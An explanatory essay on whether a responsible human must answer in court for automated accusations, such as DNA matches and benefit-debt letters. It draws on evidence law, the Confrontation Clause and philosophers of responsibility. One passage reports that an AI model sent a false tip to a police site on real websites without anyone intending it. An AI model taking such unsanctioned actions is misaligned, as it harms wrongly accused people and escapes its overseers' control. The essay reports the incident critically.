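# Must a human be available in court to defend an automated decision?

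## What it means to ask for a human behind an automated accusation

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces with little or no human judgment in the individual case. Some automated decisions are also accusations, because the output amounts to a claim, stated or implied, that a particular person did something wrong, for example that he left his DNA at a murder scene or that she received a benefit she wasn't entitled to. Scholars disagree about whether such an algorithmic accusation can be fair when no human has to answer for it. Some hold that a responsible human, an identifiable person whom a court can call to answer for the output, must come to the hearing and take questions. Others think it is enough that someone checked the output beforehand, or that the accused's own experts can test the software.

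Courts have long relied on machines. *Machine Testimony* (2017), by the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth, describes American judges ruling on blood tests and a breath tester called the Drunk-O-Meter by the 1940s, and on the output of commercial tabulating machines by the 1960s. Judges now routinely admit the results of proprietary programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. Roth thinks the shift to machine evidence has on the whole made fact-finding more accurate and objective. But a DNA program does far more of the reasoning than a thermometer does, and its mistakes can be hard to see from outside. In Britain, the Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute hundreds of the people who ran its branches.

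In *Human Confrontation* (2026), the legal scholar Ronald Coleman imagines a homicide scene with three bodies and no living person. Small robots collect DNA, drones fly the samples to a laboratory, and robotic arms carry out each stage of testing. An AI system matches the result to a man in a criminal database, and a language model drafts the report. When the prosecutor offers the report at the man's trial, the defence objects that he has had no chance to confront his accuser. The prosecutor asks whom he could confront. Coleman presents the story as a simplified extrapolation from current forensic practice.

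The other situation is a benefits office, invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A woman earns 12,000 dollars between January and June, loses her job, and draws unemployment benefit from July to December. The office's software has only her annual income, so it divides the 12,000 by twelve and records her as earning 1,000 a month, including in the months when she earned nothing. It then generates a letter demanding the benefit back. No prosecutor has charged her with anything, and there will be no hearing unless she asks for one.

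### Why courts prefer a witness they can question

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the opposing side. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. If a neighbour testifies that she saw the defendant at the house, the defence can ask her how far away she was standing. If a police officer testifies that the neighbour told him this, her remark is hearsay, and questioning the officer will reveal little about how well she could see. A customer's letter of complaint, however, is not hearsay when a party offers it only to show that the customer complained.

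The committee that drafted the US Federal Rules of Evidence explained why the law disfavors hearsay in notes reprinted in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A witness may perceive, remember or describe an event badly. Some writers add insincerity, though the committee regarded it as an aspect of the other weaknesses. The Anglo-American tradition guards against these dangers with an oath, the witness's presence before whoever decides the facts, and cross-examination. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a reason for each in *California v. Green* (1970). The oath impresses on the witness the seriousness of the occasion and exposes her to a penalty for perjury, her presence lets the jury judge her manner, and cross-examination serves to uncover the truth. The committee was cautious about cross-examination, describing faith in it as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

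English courts once lacked these protections. Prosecutors read out depositions that magistrates had taken in private, and prisoners demanded to see their accusers face to face. At Sir Walter Raleigh's treason trial in 1603, much of the case consisted of statements by a man called Cobham, who had implicated Raleigh in a plot to seize the throne. Cobham had since retracted in writing, and Raleigh believed that he would now testify in his favour. The court never called Cobham, and Raleigh was found guilty without the chance to have his accuser withdraw the accusation in court.

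The witness in *Green*, sixteen-year-old Melvin Porter, had named Green as the supplier of the marijuana he was selling. At trial Porter became evasive and said that LSD had left him unable to remember how he got the drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court saw no constitutional objection to using a witness's earlier statements so long as he is on the stand and open to full cross-examination, because he must then affirm, deny or qualify what he said before. It left the state court to decide whether Porter's claimed memory loss had made the cross-examination inadequate. The same problem arises with anyone who comes to court on behalf of a machine and does not know the answers.

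In US criminal cases, the Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment adds a second protection to the hearsay rule. It gives an accused person the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Since 2004 the Supreme Court has applied it only to testimonial statements, roughly those that someone makes to serve as evidence in a prosecution. In Massachusetts, according to the state's *Guide to Evidence* (2025), hearsay from the prosecution must satisfy the hearsay rule and then the Confrontation Clause, whereas in a civil case a recognised hearsay exception is enough. The woman with the benefits debt cannot invoke the Clause because nobody is prosecuting her.

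Software does not fit this scheme well. The 2013 wording of Rule 801 of the federal rules defines a statement as something a person asserts, so machine output is not a statement and therefore not hearsay. (The U.S. Supreme Court has since ordered an amendment to the rule, effective 1 December 2026.) Roth describes the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom US prosecutors charged with illegally re-entering the country. He insisted that the officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer typed satellite coordinates into Google Earth, and the program placed a labelled digital tack north of the border. In 2015 a federal appeals court acknowledged that a tack placed by hand would be classic hearsay, but it allowed this one because a program had placed it. The prosecution only had to show that the image was what it purported to be.

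Courts have never required live witnesses for everything. The drafting committee observed that much out-of-court evidence is better than much courtroom testimony, and that courts often have to choose between imperfect evidence and none. The hearsay rule therefore has many exceptions. For example, a court may admit a dying person's statement about who attacked her, although no lawyer can question her.

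### Three people who might have to answer

The phrase "responsible human" can refer to epistemic, moral or legal responsibility. Epistemic responsibility means being answerable for having adequate grounds for a claim. Moral responsibility means being answerable for the wrong or harm done by making the claim or acting on it. Legal responsibility is whatever liability the law assigns, such as a duty to pay compensation or reverse a decision.

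In the benefits office, epistemic, moral and legal responsibility can fall on three different people or bodies. A developer at a software company decided that the program should spread annual income evenly over the year. She needed grounds for believing that this accurately reflects monthly earnings, but she had none, since many claimants work for only part of a year. She is epistemically responsible for the false figure, although she has never heard of the claimant. The caseworker operating the system sees from the claimant's payslips that the figure is wrong, but releases the letter anyway because he has a target to meet. He believes nothing false, but he is morally responsible for what the letter does to her. The agency is legally obliged to defend the decision on appeal and to repay anything it wrongly collected.

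Real cases are less clear. The developer would share the moral blame if she knew how the agency meant to use her program, and epistemic responsibility seldom belongs to one person. Roth calls a programmer only "partially" epistemically responsible for a program's output. She compares the programmer to an expert witness's doctoral supervisor, who shaped the expert's opinions but whom no court would summon to defend them. The programmer set the terms of the analysis but never observed the event that the output describes.

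Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, trace a related problem to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that computerised systems involve "many hands". On the account of blame she adopted, a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. When dozens of people write, buy, configure and run a system, each person's part may be blameless on its own or too small to count as the cause. If the payslips had never reached the caseworker's screen, it would be hard to find one person whose fault explains the letter.

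So the woman who wants to question "the person responsible" has to choose between the developer, who can explain the averaging but knows nothing of her file, and the caseworker, who knows the file but may not know how the program calculated its figure. The agency's knowledge is limited to what its staff know and what its records contain.

### Being accountable

Accountability is narrower than responsibility. Mark Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a definition that an investigator could check against the facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass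 judgment, and the actor may face consequences, from fines to a ruined reputation. Consequences need not follow in every case, but Bovens insists that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

Bovens also denies that transparency amounts to accountability. An agency could publish its averaging formula on its website, where the woman could read it, without anyone having to answer her. But if a tribunal can make the agency explain the formula, and can then reject the explanation, cancel the debt and order the agency to pay her costs, the arrangement fully meets his definition, even if neither the developer nor the caseworker attends the hearing.

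This is possible because the actor can be an organisation as well as an individual. Cooper and colleagues add that the accountable party need not have done the damage. A society may assign the role to someone because she has the money to pay, the knowledge to explain, or the rank to change things. On this definition, accountability requires somebody to answer questions, but the accused need not face whoever made the accusation. Organisations answer through people, in a hearing or by letter.

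Under this definition, live testimony can also fall short of accountability. An analyst might tell the jury that the system reported a match and that she had no part in producing it, and she might face no consequences if the match is wrong. She takes questions and the jury judges her answers, but the last element of accountability is missing unless the laboratory or the prosecutor faces some consequence for the error.

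### Four demands

People who ask for a human behind the machine may be asking for any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Demand | What the rule requires | The DNA report | The benefits debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | A named person is identifiable as answerable for the output | The report carries the name of the laboratory's head | The letter names the official in charge of debt decisions |
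| Sign-off | A person reviews, adopts or certifies the output before anyone uses it | An analyst checks the match and accepts or rejects it | A caseworker compares the figure with the payslips before the letter goes out |
| Testimony | A person is available for cross-examination about the output | The analyst answers the defence's questions at trial | An official answers the woman's questions at her appeal |
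| Exclusion | Nobody may use output that no suitable person can defend | The jury never hears of the match | The agency cannot collect on the software's figure |

A person can consistently accept one of these and refuse the next. An official might want a name on every letter, so that complaints reach someone with the power to act, but oppose individual review because tired reviewers approve whatever appears on the screen. Lawyers call that rubber-stamping, and Coleman, for one, does not count it as meaningful human involvement.

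Someone else might insist on a real check by an analyst but see no point in bringing her to court, believing that the defence would learn more from a second laboratory run than from questioning her.

Excluding evidence for lack of a human witness is the hardest step to justify. A judge may want a witness whenever one exists but still be reluctant to discard a reliable result because no human took part in the process, much as courts admit dying declarations although the speaker cannot testify. Roth does not support a general rule excluding evidence from risky machines. She argues that such a rule would be hard to draft and would exclude too much or too little, since even a complex, opaque program like Google Earth can supply accurate and useful evidence. By contrast, Coleman proposes excluding testimonial machine statements from criminal trials unless a suitable human testifies on the machine's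 behalf.

The stricter of the four demands do not always include the less strict ones, either. An engineer can testify about an output she never reviewed, so a rule may require testimony without requiring sign-off.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

The claim that a human witness is necessary for accountability is easily confused with the claim that one is sufficient. A witness is necessary if there can be no accountability without a person the accused can question, however good the software and however open its makers. A witness is sufficient if questioning that person gives the accused all the accountability he is due. Either claim can be true while the other is false. A defendant might need the source code as well as a witness, or a witness might be enough in a case where independent testing would have been enough too.

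Roth objects that treating machine output as hearsay makes a human witness both necessary and sufficient. In her view, a rule requiring a designer or operator to testify is justified only if jurors could not otherwise judge how the machine might have gone wrong. Jurors can sometimes judge this without the testimony. The witness may also merely repeat the machine's conclusion, in which case the questioning looks like scrutiny but doesn't test the program.

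Critics of evidence law have attacked each claim separately. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, part of a debate in the *Texas Law Review*, calls it irrational to insist on live testimony before admitting standardised material such as business records, but defends courtroom safeguards as still useful for evidence produced by a routine process. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, from the same journal, disputes the claim that a live witness is enough, arguing that the mere opportunity to question a witness can shield errors at trial from later review.

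Evidence that a human witness is not enough does not show that one is unnecessary. If analysts approve nearly everything they see, that is a reason to require more than an analyst, and it may be no reason to require less. Whether evidence about accuracy can settle if a witness is necessary depends on what the witness is for. Coleman requires a human chiefly for the sake of the defendant's dignity, and he would keep the requirement even if machines stopped making mistakes. Learning that retesting a sample exposes more errors than a defence lawyer does would not change the mind of someone who shares his view, but it would nearly settle the question for someone who values the witness only as a way to find errors.

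## The duty of an accuser to answer for the accusation

Some people who want a human witness would go on wanting one even if machines never made mistakes. One group of them is concerned with how accusers behave. An accusation of crime helps to bring punishment on someone, and these writers think that whoever makes it must be willing to answer for it, true or false. Roth gives a compact version of the argument in *Machine Testimony*. Its steps are:

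1. Accusing someone of a crime is a grave act, and whoever does it should take moral responsibility for the claim.
2. As far as anyone knows, a machine can neither take moral responsibility for a statement nor understand how grave an accusation is.
3. People can do both.
4. People sometimes build machines to do the accusing, and prosecutors sometimes use the output without calling anyone who is morally or epistemically responsible for it.
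5. When nobody vouches for the accusation in court, therefore, some of the moral commitment that should come with it may be missing.

Roth does not state step 1 in this passage, but just before it she argues that accusers should stand behind their accusations. She cautiously concludes that something "may be lost", and a loss can be worth bearing if the evidence is strong. A courtroom rule would follow from her argument only if a hearing is where people take responsibility for their accusations, and if going without their testimony is worse than going without the evidence. Roth claims neither. She allows that a fixed rule requiring programmers to testify about certain kinds of software might burden the state too heavily.

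Step 2 has some support from philosophy. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) imagine an autopilot that steers a ship to safety. It makes sense to be impressed or happy, but not to admire the autopilot as one would a captain, or to resent it if the ship runs aground. People reserve such attitudes for those who can take part in relationships with them. Since Roth wrote in 2017, language models have become able to produce a fluent paragraph on why a false accusation is a serious matter. But taking responsibility also involves having something to lose, and no court can fine a program or damage its standing among its neighbours.

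### Owning a claim

Roth explains what is missing by citing the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote around 1902 that "to assert a proposition is to make oneself responsible for its truth". Philosophers call this the commitment theory of assertion. An actor who says "he killed her" on stage commits himself to nothing. If he says the same words to a detective, he owes her his reasons if she asks, should withdraw the claim if he finds he was mistaken, and deserves blame if he was careless. A thermometer also conveys information, but nobody expects a broken one to withdraw its reading.

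On this theory, a match printed by a DNA program has the form of an accusation, but nobody has accused the defendant until a person adopts it. Roth worries that juries may hear a match that nobody has adopted.

An AI system came close to acting as an accuser in July 2026. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a series of cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody at the company intended. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

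If a resident had sent that tip, detectives could have asked her how she knew, and she could have withdrawn it. Because a model sent it, nobody could defend or withdraw it until the company discovered it. Anthropic could still answer for letting its models act on live websites. It called the impact of the incidents minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But it could hardly vouch for the tip, which was false. An organisation can therefore have a duty to answer for an accusation that no one should defend.

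This suggests a use for Roth's demand that she does not mention. Suppose such a tip had named a man and the police had charged him. A prosecutor who had to find someone to vouch for the tip would have found nobody, and would have had to ask why. That search would have exposed the problem before any questioning in court.

Roth also suspects that machines make accusing easier. In *People v. Offermann* (1953), a New York court called the use of police radar "push button justice" and likened it to "push button war". Roth points out that the court was writing only eight years after Hiroshima. Some people fear push-button war partly because those who wage it never have to look at their victims, and she conjectures, without measurements, that accusing someone may also become easier when an algorithm does it. However, an officer with no radar gun may accuse drivers of speeding because he dislikes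 the look of them. Automation can also make accusing easier simply by making it cheaper. If a letter costs almost nothing to generate, the benefits office from the previous section can send one to everybody whose figures look odd and leave the checking to the people who complain.

### Facing the person accused

Roth takes the idea of standing behind an accusation from Sherman Clark, a law professor at the University of Michigan. In *An Accuser-Obligation Approach to the Confrontation Clause*, Clark (2003) accepts that confrontation protects defendants from unreliable evidence, but thinks courts should understand it primarily as a duty of witnesses. He notes that the Sixth Amendment gives defendants a right "to be confronted with" their accusers, so the witness must do the confronting. He also uses "confront" in the sense of confronting a problem, which means admitting that it matters and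 dealing with it. He wants accusers to face up in this way to what they are asking the court to do.

Clark argues that testifying against someone is an act as well as a source of information. A prosecution witness asks the community to punish one of its members. He finds the same idea in the Book of Deuteronomy, which requires the witnesses in a capital case to be the first to strike the condemned man, so that they cannot hide in the crowd after accusing him. Similarly, he thinks the oath commits a witness personally to her account, besides reminding her of the penalties for perjury. He suggests that Americans want to see themselves as people who would not stab a man in the back even if they were sure he deserved it.

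In one of Clark's examples, a man who believes that his neighbour sells drugs reports her to the police, then flees the jurisdiction to avoid facing her in court. Clark would keep the report from the jury, because the man knew or intended that it would get her into official trouble and then refused to answer for it. The jury could see a UPS driver's routine record of parcels delivered to the same house without the driver testifying, because he was not accusing anyone when he wrote it. Clark's test does not turn on reliability, so it might exclude a statement that everybody considers completely reliable.

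Clark makes allowances for witnesses who cannot come. Someone who dies before the trial has not necessarily shirked the duty to answer for an accusation, and he would let a court hear a murder victim's last words naming her killer. He would not make the same allowance for an accuser who ran away and then happened to die.

The essay appeared the year before the U.S. Supreme Court limited the Confrontation Clause to testimonial statements. Clark supported a version of that limit, which his colleague Richard Friedman had proposed, and wanted to supply the reason for it. He concedes that he can only suggest, not prove, what confrontation means to Americans, and that their criminal justice system relies on informers and on undercover officers who lie to people in order to betray them. He answers that a community that often behaves shamefully has all the more need of practices that express what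 it would like to be. This argument from American self-image gives an English or French court little reason to demand a witness. But the narrower idea, that people who ask for someone's punishment should not pretend they had no part in it, does not depend on being American.

Software partly resembles both of Clark's examples. A DNA program written for crime laboratories is like the neighbour's report because its makers and users know exactly what the output is for, and like the driver's record because nobody who wrote the program had this defendant in mind. Whether anyone has shirked a duty depends on why the human accuser is missing. If a laboratory replaced its analysts with machines, the state caused the absence, and Coleman would treat that as evading confrontation even if the police never thought about the consequences for trials. Clark's test gives more weight to motive. A laboratory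 that automates to stop contaminating samples has done nothing cowardly, but a prosecutor who then declines to put anybody forward might have.

Clark returned to the subject two decades later in *Confronting Algorithms* (2024). He worries that people who hand morally serious tasks to AI systems may stop feeling responsible for the results. He thinks this is bad for them as well as for those they affect, because bearing responsibility helps people develop empathy, honesty and dignity, which he regards as part of living well. He therefore looks for "conscience catchers", practices that do some ordinary job and also make people feel responsible for what they are doing. His example from criminal trials is the Confrontation Clause, and he wants similar devices for decisions about investment and marketing, which are less dramatic but involve many more people.

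He says he cannot describe precisely how to guard against the danger, and he asks lawyers, policymakers and social scientists to study it. Testimony may not have this effect on everyone who gives it. An engineer explaining a program in court for the fortieth time may feel nothing about the defendant, while the detective who chose to run the program, and who might feel a good deal, does not testify.

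Clark also does not want courts to treat the software as the accuser. According to Coleman, he calls it a "mistake" to define what algorithms do as testimony. Coleman disagrees and would have courts recognise that machines can make testimonial statements. Their dispute depends partly on case law. Clark's position is consistent with his earlier essay, which counts a statement as testimony when the person making or eliciting it knows that it may help to convict someone. Software has no such knowledge. Labelling the program a witness might also encourage what Clark fears, since the people around the program could then shift responsibility to it.

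### Hiding behind a system

Rubel and colleagues have a name for this manoeuvre. They call it agency laundering, by analogy with the criminal who mixes illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. On their definition, an agent, which may be a person or an organisation, launders its agency when five conditions hold:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some matter.
2. It arranges for something else, such as a process, a person or a piece of software, to be part of the cause of what happens there.
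3. It credits that thing, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so it obscures how far it is itself the cause.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

Rubel and colleagues discuss the Houston school district, which decided which teachers to dismiss partly by using EVAAS, a statistical system that scores teachers from their pupils' test results. The teachers' scores depend so heavily on one another that recalculating one means recalculating all of them, which is costly, so in practice a teacher could not check her own. The district argued that EVAAS reliably measures pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that, even if it does, it does not thereby measure how much a particular teacher contributed to that progress. They cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association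 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. Teachers were therefore told that they had lost their jobs for being ineffective, when this was probably not the reason. By defending the measure's reliability, the district avoided explaining why it had chosen to dismiss people using a measure that did not show what they had done.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject and picks a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it. When colleagues complain, she tells them the committee decided. Another head might appoint a committee because she believes in shared government, and she would have nothing to hide even if it reached the same result. An institution can use software without laundering if it says plainly that the decision is its own.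 Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin Supreme Court did something like this in *Loomis*, a case about a computerised risk score used in sentencing.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* revisits an older version of the same complaint. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum listed people's readiness to blame the computer as one of the barriers to accountability. The laundering account adds that the blame may be part of the design, which changes who ought to answer. Roth describes the prosecution of a man named Hillary, in which two programs for interpreting DNA mixtures disagreed about whether he was a likely contributor. According to Roth, the district attorney had shopped around until she found a program that would include him. Suppose a prosecutor in that position presents the favourable result as what the software found. Calling the programmer would not solve the problem, because he can explain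 his method truthfully without knowing about the shopping. His evidence might even make the result look more neutral than it was. The prosecutor is the one who should answer, but prosecutors do not ordinarily testify in their own cases. A rule requiring the prosecution to disclose every program it tried would address the prosecutor's conduct more directly than a right to question an engineer.

### When nobody seems responsible enough

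All these arguments assume that somebody ought to answer. *The Responsibility Gap*, by the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), gives a reason to doubt this. People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because she controls it and can know how it will behave. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it runs, in ways its maker cannot predict even in principle. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold her responsible for results she could neither foresee nor prevent. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

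The objection is serious for epistemic responsibility. If a facial recognition program has learned from millions of photographs, no programmer wrote the rule it used to pick out this defendant, and nobody may be able to explain why it did. Roth's argument requires a person who is morally or epistemically responsible, and in such a case there may be no one who is epistemically responsible.

The argument that automated systems leave a gap in responsibility is much weaker against moral responsibility for the accusation itself. A prosecutor who puts a program's output before a jury knows that she is accusing someone, even if she does not understand how the program works. She also knows what she is using it for and controls whether to use it. If she knows that nobody can explain or predict its results, she must answer for using it anyway. Rubel and colleagues make a similar point about companies,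 drawing on Mark Coeckelbergh and Ger Wackers, who argue that organisations running complex and vulnerable systems must try to imagine what could go wrong and cannot simply let them run and then offer surprise as an excuse. The gap is widest where a system acts without a person in between, as the model did when it sent its tip to the Philadelphia police, but even there Anthropic had decided to let its models reach live websites.

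Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but argue that people can choose to fill them. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm done by autonomous weapons under her command. Maximilian Kiener (2022), in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, rejects that proposal and defends a more modest one. He compares taking responsibility to giving consent, which changes what people may do to one another just because someone says the right words. In his view, a person can make herself answerable, before or after the fact, for harm that an AI system causes, even though she is not to blame for it.

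Kiener's proposal would help a defendant accused by an algorithm know whom to ask, because a laboratory director could declare that she will answer for every match her machines report. But her declaration would not give her grounds for the accusation. If she cannot find out why the program picked him, she can apologise, pay compensation or withdraw the result, but she cannot give him reasons to believe it. On Peirce's theory she would be taking responsibility for the truth of something she cannot defend, which is rash when a man's liberty is at stake. Institutions might also give the role to a junior operator to have someone to blame. And because a director can take on answerability by signing a document, the argument requires her to testify only when combined with Clark's premise that an accuser must face the person she accuses.

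### Standing behind someone else's claim

Roth herself raises the other main objection, that the programmer is not the source of what a program reports. She cites a case in which a federal appeals court said that technicians could not independently affirm or deny that a blood sample contained drugs, because they could only refer to the data the machine had printed. Programmers also don't always know what a complex program will do. If the programmer never made the claim, it seems odd to ask her to honour a commitment to it.

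Roth's answer comes from the history of the Confrontation Clause. Justices of the peace used to question witnesses in private, often in their own parlours, and write down what they said, and the Crown came to use these documents at trial in place of the witnesses. The justice was not the source of the accusation, but he chose the questions and shaped the document, which might carry his omissions and slant. Roth thinks that people who build accusing machines for the state, or under contract with it, are in a comparable position. They decide what the machine measures and how it reports the result, so they have something to answer for even though the accusation is not theirs.

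The comparison helps the vouching argument less than it first appears to. The remedy for the justice's document was to bring in the witness whose words it recorded. Nobody proposed having the justice testify in her place, and there is no such witness behind the machine.

Clark's essay suggests a better answer, although he was not writing about machines. He recalls the preacher who breaks off his sermon to ask, "Can I get a witness?" The preacher wants people to stand up and say amen, making his truth their own, rather than to testify that they saw the events he described. A person can commit herself to a claim that began with someone else, as a doctor does when she reads a colleague's scan, agrees with it and tells the patient that he has a tumour. She did not take the scan, but she has looked at it and will have to explain herself if she is wrong. In the same way, an analyst can check the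 program's reading against the DNA data and, if she finds it sound, adopt it as her own conclusion.

A witness's endorsement of a machine's output is worth only as much as the checking behind it. If she has just read the result off the screen, she is repeating it and has not made the commitment that Roth is looking for. If nobody can check the output, nobody can honestly endorse it, and a court would have to decide whether to admit it with nobody to answer for it.

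The programmer can honestly vouch that the program does what she designed it to do and has performed well in tests. Roth suggests that she could do this before a scientific commission, and return whenever the software changes, without attending each trial. The commission would probably understand her answers better than most jurors would. But she would still have said nothing about the man on trial. For someone to answer for the accusation against him, they have to look at the evidence in his case and be prepared to tell him that they believe the accusation.

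## The claim to be accused by a person

Clark's argument concerns what an accuser ought to do. Coleman, who would require a human witness even for a machine that never made mistakes, starts from what the accused can claim. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Every human being has an inherent worth, and nobody may treat her merely as a means.
2. When someone's freedom is at stake, respect for that worth requires the accuser to face him and acknowledge him as a human being.
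3. A machine cannot acknowledge anyone, and neither source code nor written answers about a program make up for this.
4. A lawyer can push a human witness to assert the accusation in front of the accused or to disavow it.
5. Only a human witness, therefore, can give the accused what confrontation owes him.

Coleman adds that a defendant who can question a person takes part in his own defence and is less likely to feel powerless. He writes that having to ask an automated booking agent for a human representative is annoying, and that the equivalent in a criminal court would be "dystopian". Since a language model can now answer questions and withdraw what it said, the argument depends heavily on the claim that a machine cannot acknowledge anyone.

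The argument depends even more on the claim that respect requires the accuser to face the accused. Someone could agree that all people have equal worth and still think that a fair and accurate trial respects that worth, whatever produced the evidence.

### Face to face

The U.S. Supreme Court case that deals most directly with facing an accuser is *Coy v. Iowa* (1988). Coleman cites it only briefly and relies more on *Crawford v. Washington*, the 2004 decision that limited the Confrontation Clause to testimonial statements. In *Coy*, a man was charged with sexually assaulting two 13-year-old girls. Under a new state law, the trial judge put a screen between him and the girls while they testified. He could see them dimly, but they could not see him. The Iowa Supreme Court found no violation because his lawyer could still cross-examine them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two,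 holding that the Confrontation Clause guarantees a face-to-face meeting as well as cross-examination.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that people have long thought a trial unfair if the accused cannot meet his accusers. He quoted a Roman governor in the Acts of the Apostles, President Eisenhower on the manners of Abilene, Kansas, and the everyday challenge "Look me in the eye and say that." He also thought it harder to lie about someone to his face, though he accepted that facing the accused might upset a truthful victim. His opinion does not mention dignity. Roth introduced that idea in *Machine Testimony*, where she read "Look me in the eye and say that" as a demand to be recognised as a full person, and Coleman follows her.

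*Coy* supports Coleman's argument because the screen did not hinder the defence lawyer's questions, so the defendant must have lost something else. But the Clause guarantees little acknowledgement. Scalia noted that a witness may "studiously look elsewhere" while testifying, and that the jury may draw its own conclusions.

The right to a face-to-face meeting can also give way to other people's needs. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), summarised in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the right is not absolute. In *Pitts v. Mississippi* (November 2025), the justices repeated that a judge may screen a child witness when this is necessary to protect her from trauma. But they ruled against Mississippi, whose statute provided for screening, because a judge must find it necessary in the particular case. SCOTUSblog's *Pitts v. Mississippi*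 records the vote as 9–0. These cases show that courts weigh the accused's interest in facing the accuser against other interests, but not that a court could do without a human accuser, since a child behind a screen still makes the accusation herself.

Coleman uses the example of Sir Walter Raleigh, who in 1603 demanded that the court bring Cobham before him "face to face". Raleigh said there would have been witnesses if the case had concerned "a small copyhold", a minor holding of land, but he was on trial for his life. In *Crawford*, the Supreme Court blamed the judges for refusing to let Raleigh confront Cobham, and Coleman infers that the Constitution's drafters cared about more than reliability.

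Sheley (2022), on whom Coleman relies, argues in *The Dignitary Confrontation Clause* that a defendant has an interest in asserting his "moral presence" against a witness who may be lying. She stresses Raleigh's insistence that Cobham was alive and in the same building, but Raleigh also said, "If my accuser were dead or abroad, it were something." He seems to have accepted that an accuser who could not come was a different matter. Her argument draws on psychological research about guilt and deceit, so it is hard to extend to a program, which feels no guilt. An analyst who testifies about the program's output has usually told no lie that the defendant could shame her for.

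Coleman also points to the wording of the Sixth Amendment, which gives the accused a right to be "confronted" with the witnesses, not a right to contest the evidence. An 1828 dictionary defines confronting as setting people face to face. The defence can contest a DNA match by retesting the sample, but on this reading it can confront only a human being. However, a judge who gives "confronted" its old meaning may do the same with "witnesses" and conclude that the Clause does not cover machines at all.

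Coleman quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who defines dignity as the status of someone who can govern her own conduct by reasons and is therefore "capable of giving and entitled to give an account of herself", which others must pay attention to. This supports a right to be heard better than it supports a right to face an accuser. At a criminal trial, a defendant can give his account to the judge and jury, who are human even if the evidence against him came from a machine. Waldron's definition applies more strongly to the benefits office. The woman with the false debt could explain that she lost her job in June, but the software has nowhere to enter her explanation, and nobody will hear it unless she appeals.

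### A human decision and a human accuser

The legal scholar Aziz Huq has examined a related claim, that people are entitled to have a human make important official decisions about them. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq found each possible justification inadequate and proposed a right to better decisions instead, whether people or machines make them.

Coleman cites Huq's remark that people often value being involved in a decision even if it changes nothing, but Huq denied that this could justify a right to a human decision. He argued that the right to counsel mostly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for him, not his personal involvement. He also questioned whether human officials show people more respect than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge someone in minutes, take a dislike to her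 and air her failings in public, which would not happen if a machine decided.

Huq also considered people who accept that a decision is correct but hope that a human will soften its effects. He replied that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right. Roth (2016), in *Trial by Machine*, worries more about losing mercy and lists it with dignity and equity among the values that human "safety valves" protect. But however valuable mercy is, it is a reason to keep a human judge or prosecutor, not to have a laboratory analyst testify about a DNA match, because the analyst cannot grant it.

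In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues for a human decision on grounds much closer to Coleman's. She considers judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people whose lives they decide about. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that would save someone's life, Susienka argues that the person is owed a decision by someone who appreciates what it means for their particular life. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision, and regards it as part of "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term. Roughly, it means treating the fact that someone is a person as a constraint on how one may act towards them.

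Susienka argues that something would be missing even if human experts agreed with everything the AI system decided. She distinguishes this from the responsibility gap, which concerns who should answer when something goes wrong. She also argues that people who hand such decisions to AI damage their own dignity, because they stop exercising the abilities that taking responsibility requires. This resembles Clark's worry that people lose the habit of feeling responsible. She counts Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, although he rejected the arguments for one.

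Coleman and Susienka require a human at different moments. Coleman wants someone to face the accused after a machine has produced the accusation, and Susienka wants someone to make the decision itself. A criminal trial that relies on an automated DNA report could satisfy much of what Susienka asks without any witness for the machine, if the prosecutor, jury and judge think about the case when they decide on the charge, guilt and sentence, and do not simply defer to the report. Conversely, an official who comes to the benefits appeal and courteously explains how the software calculated the debt has acknowledged the woman, but nobody has borne the weight of deciding to pursue her.

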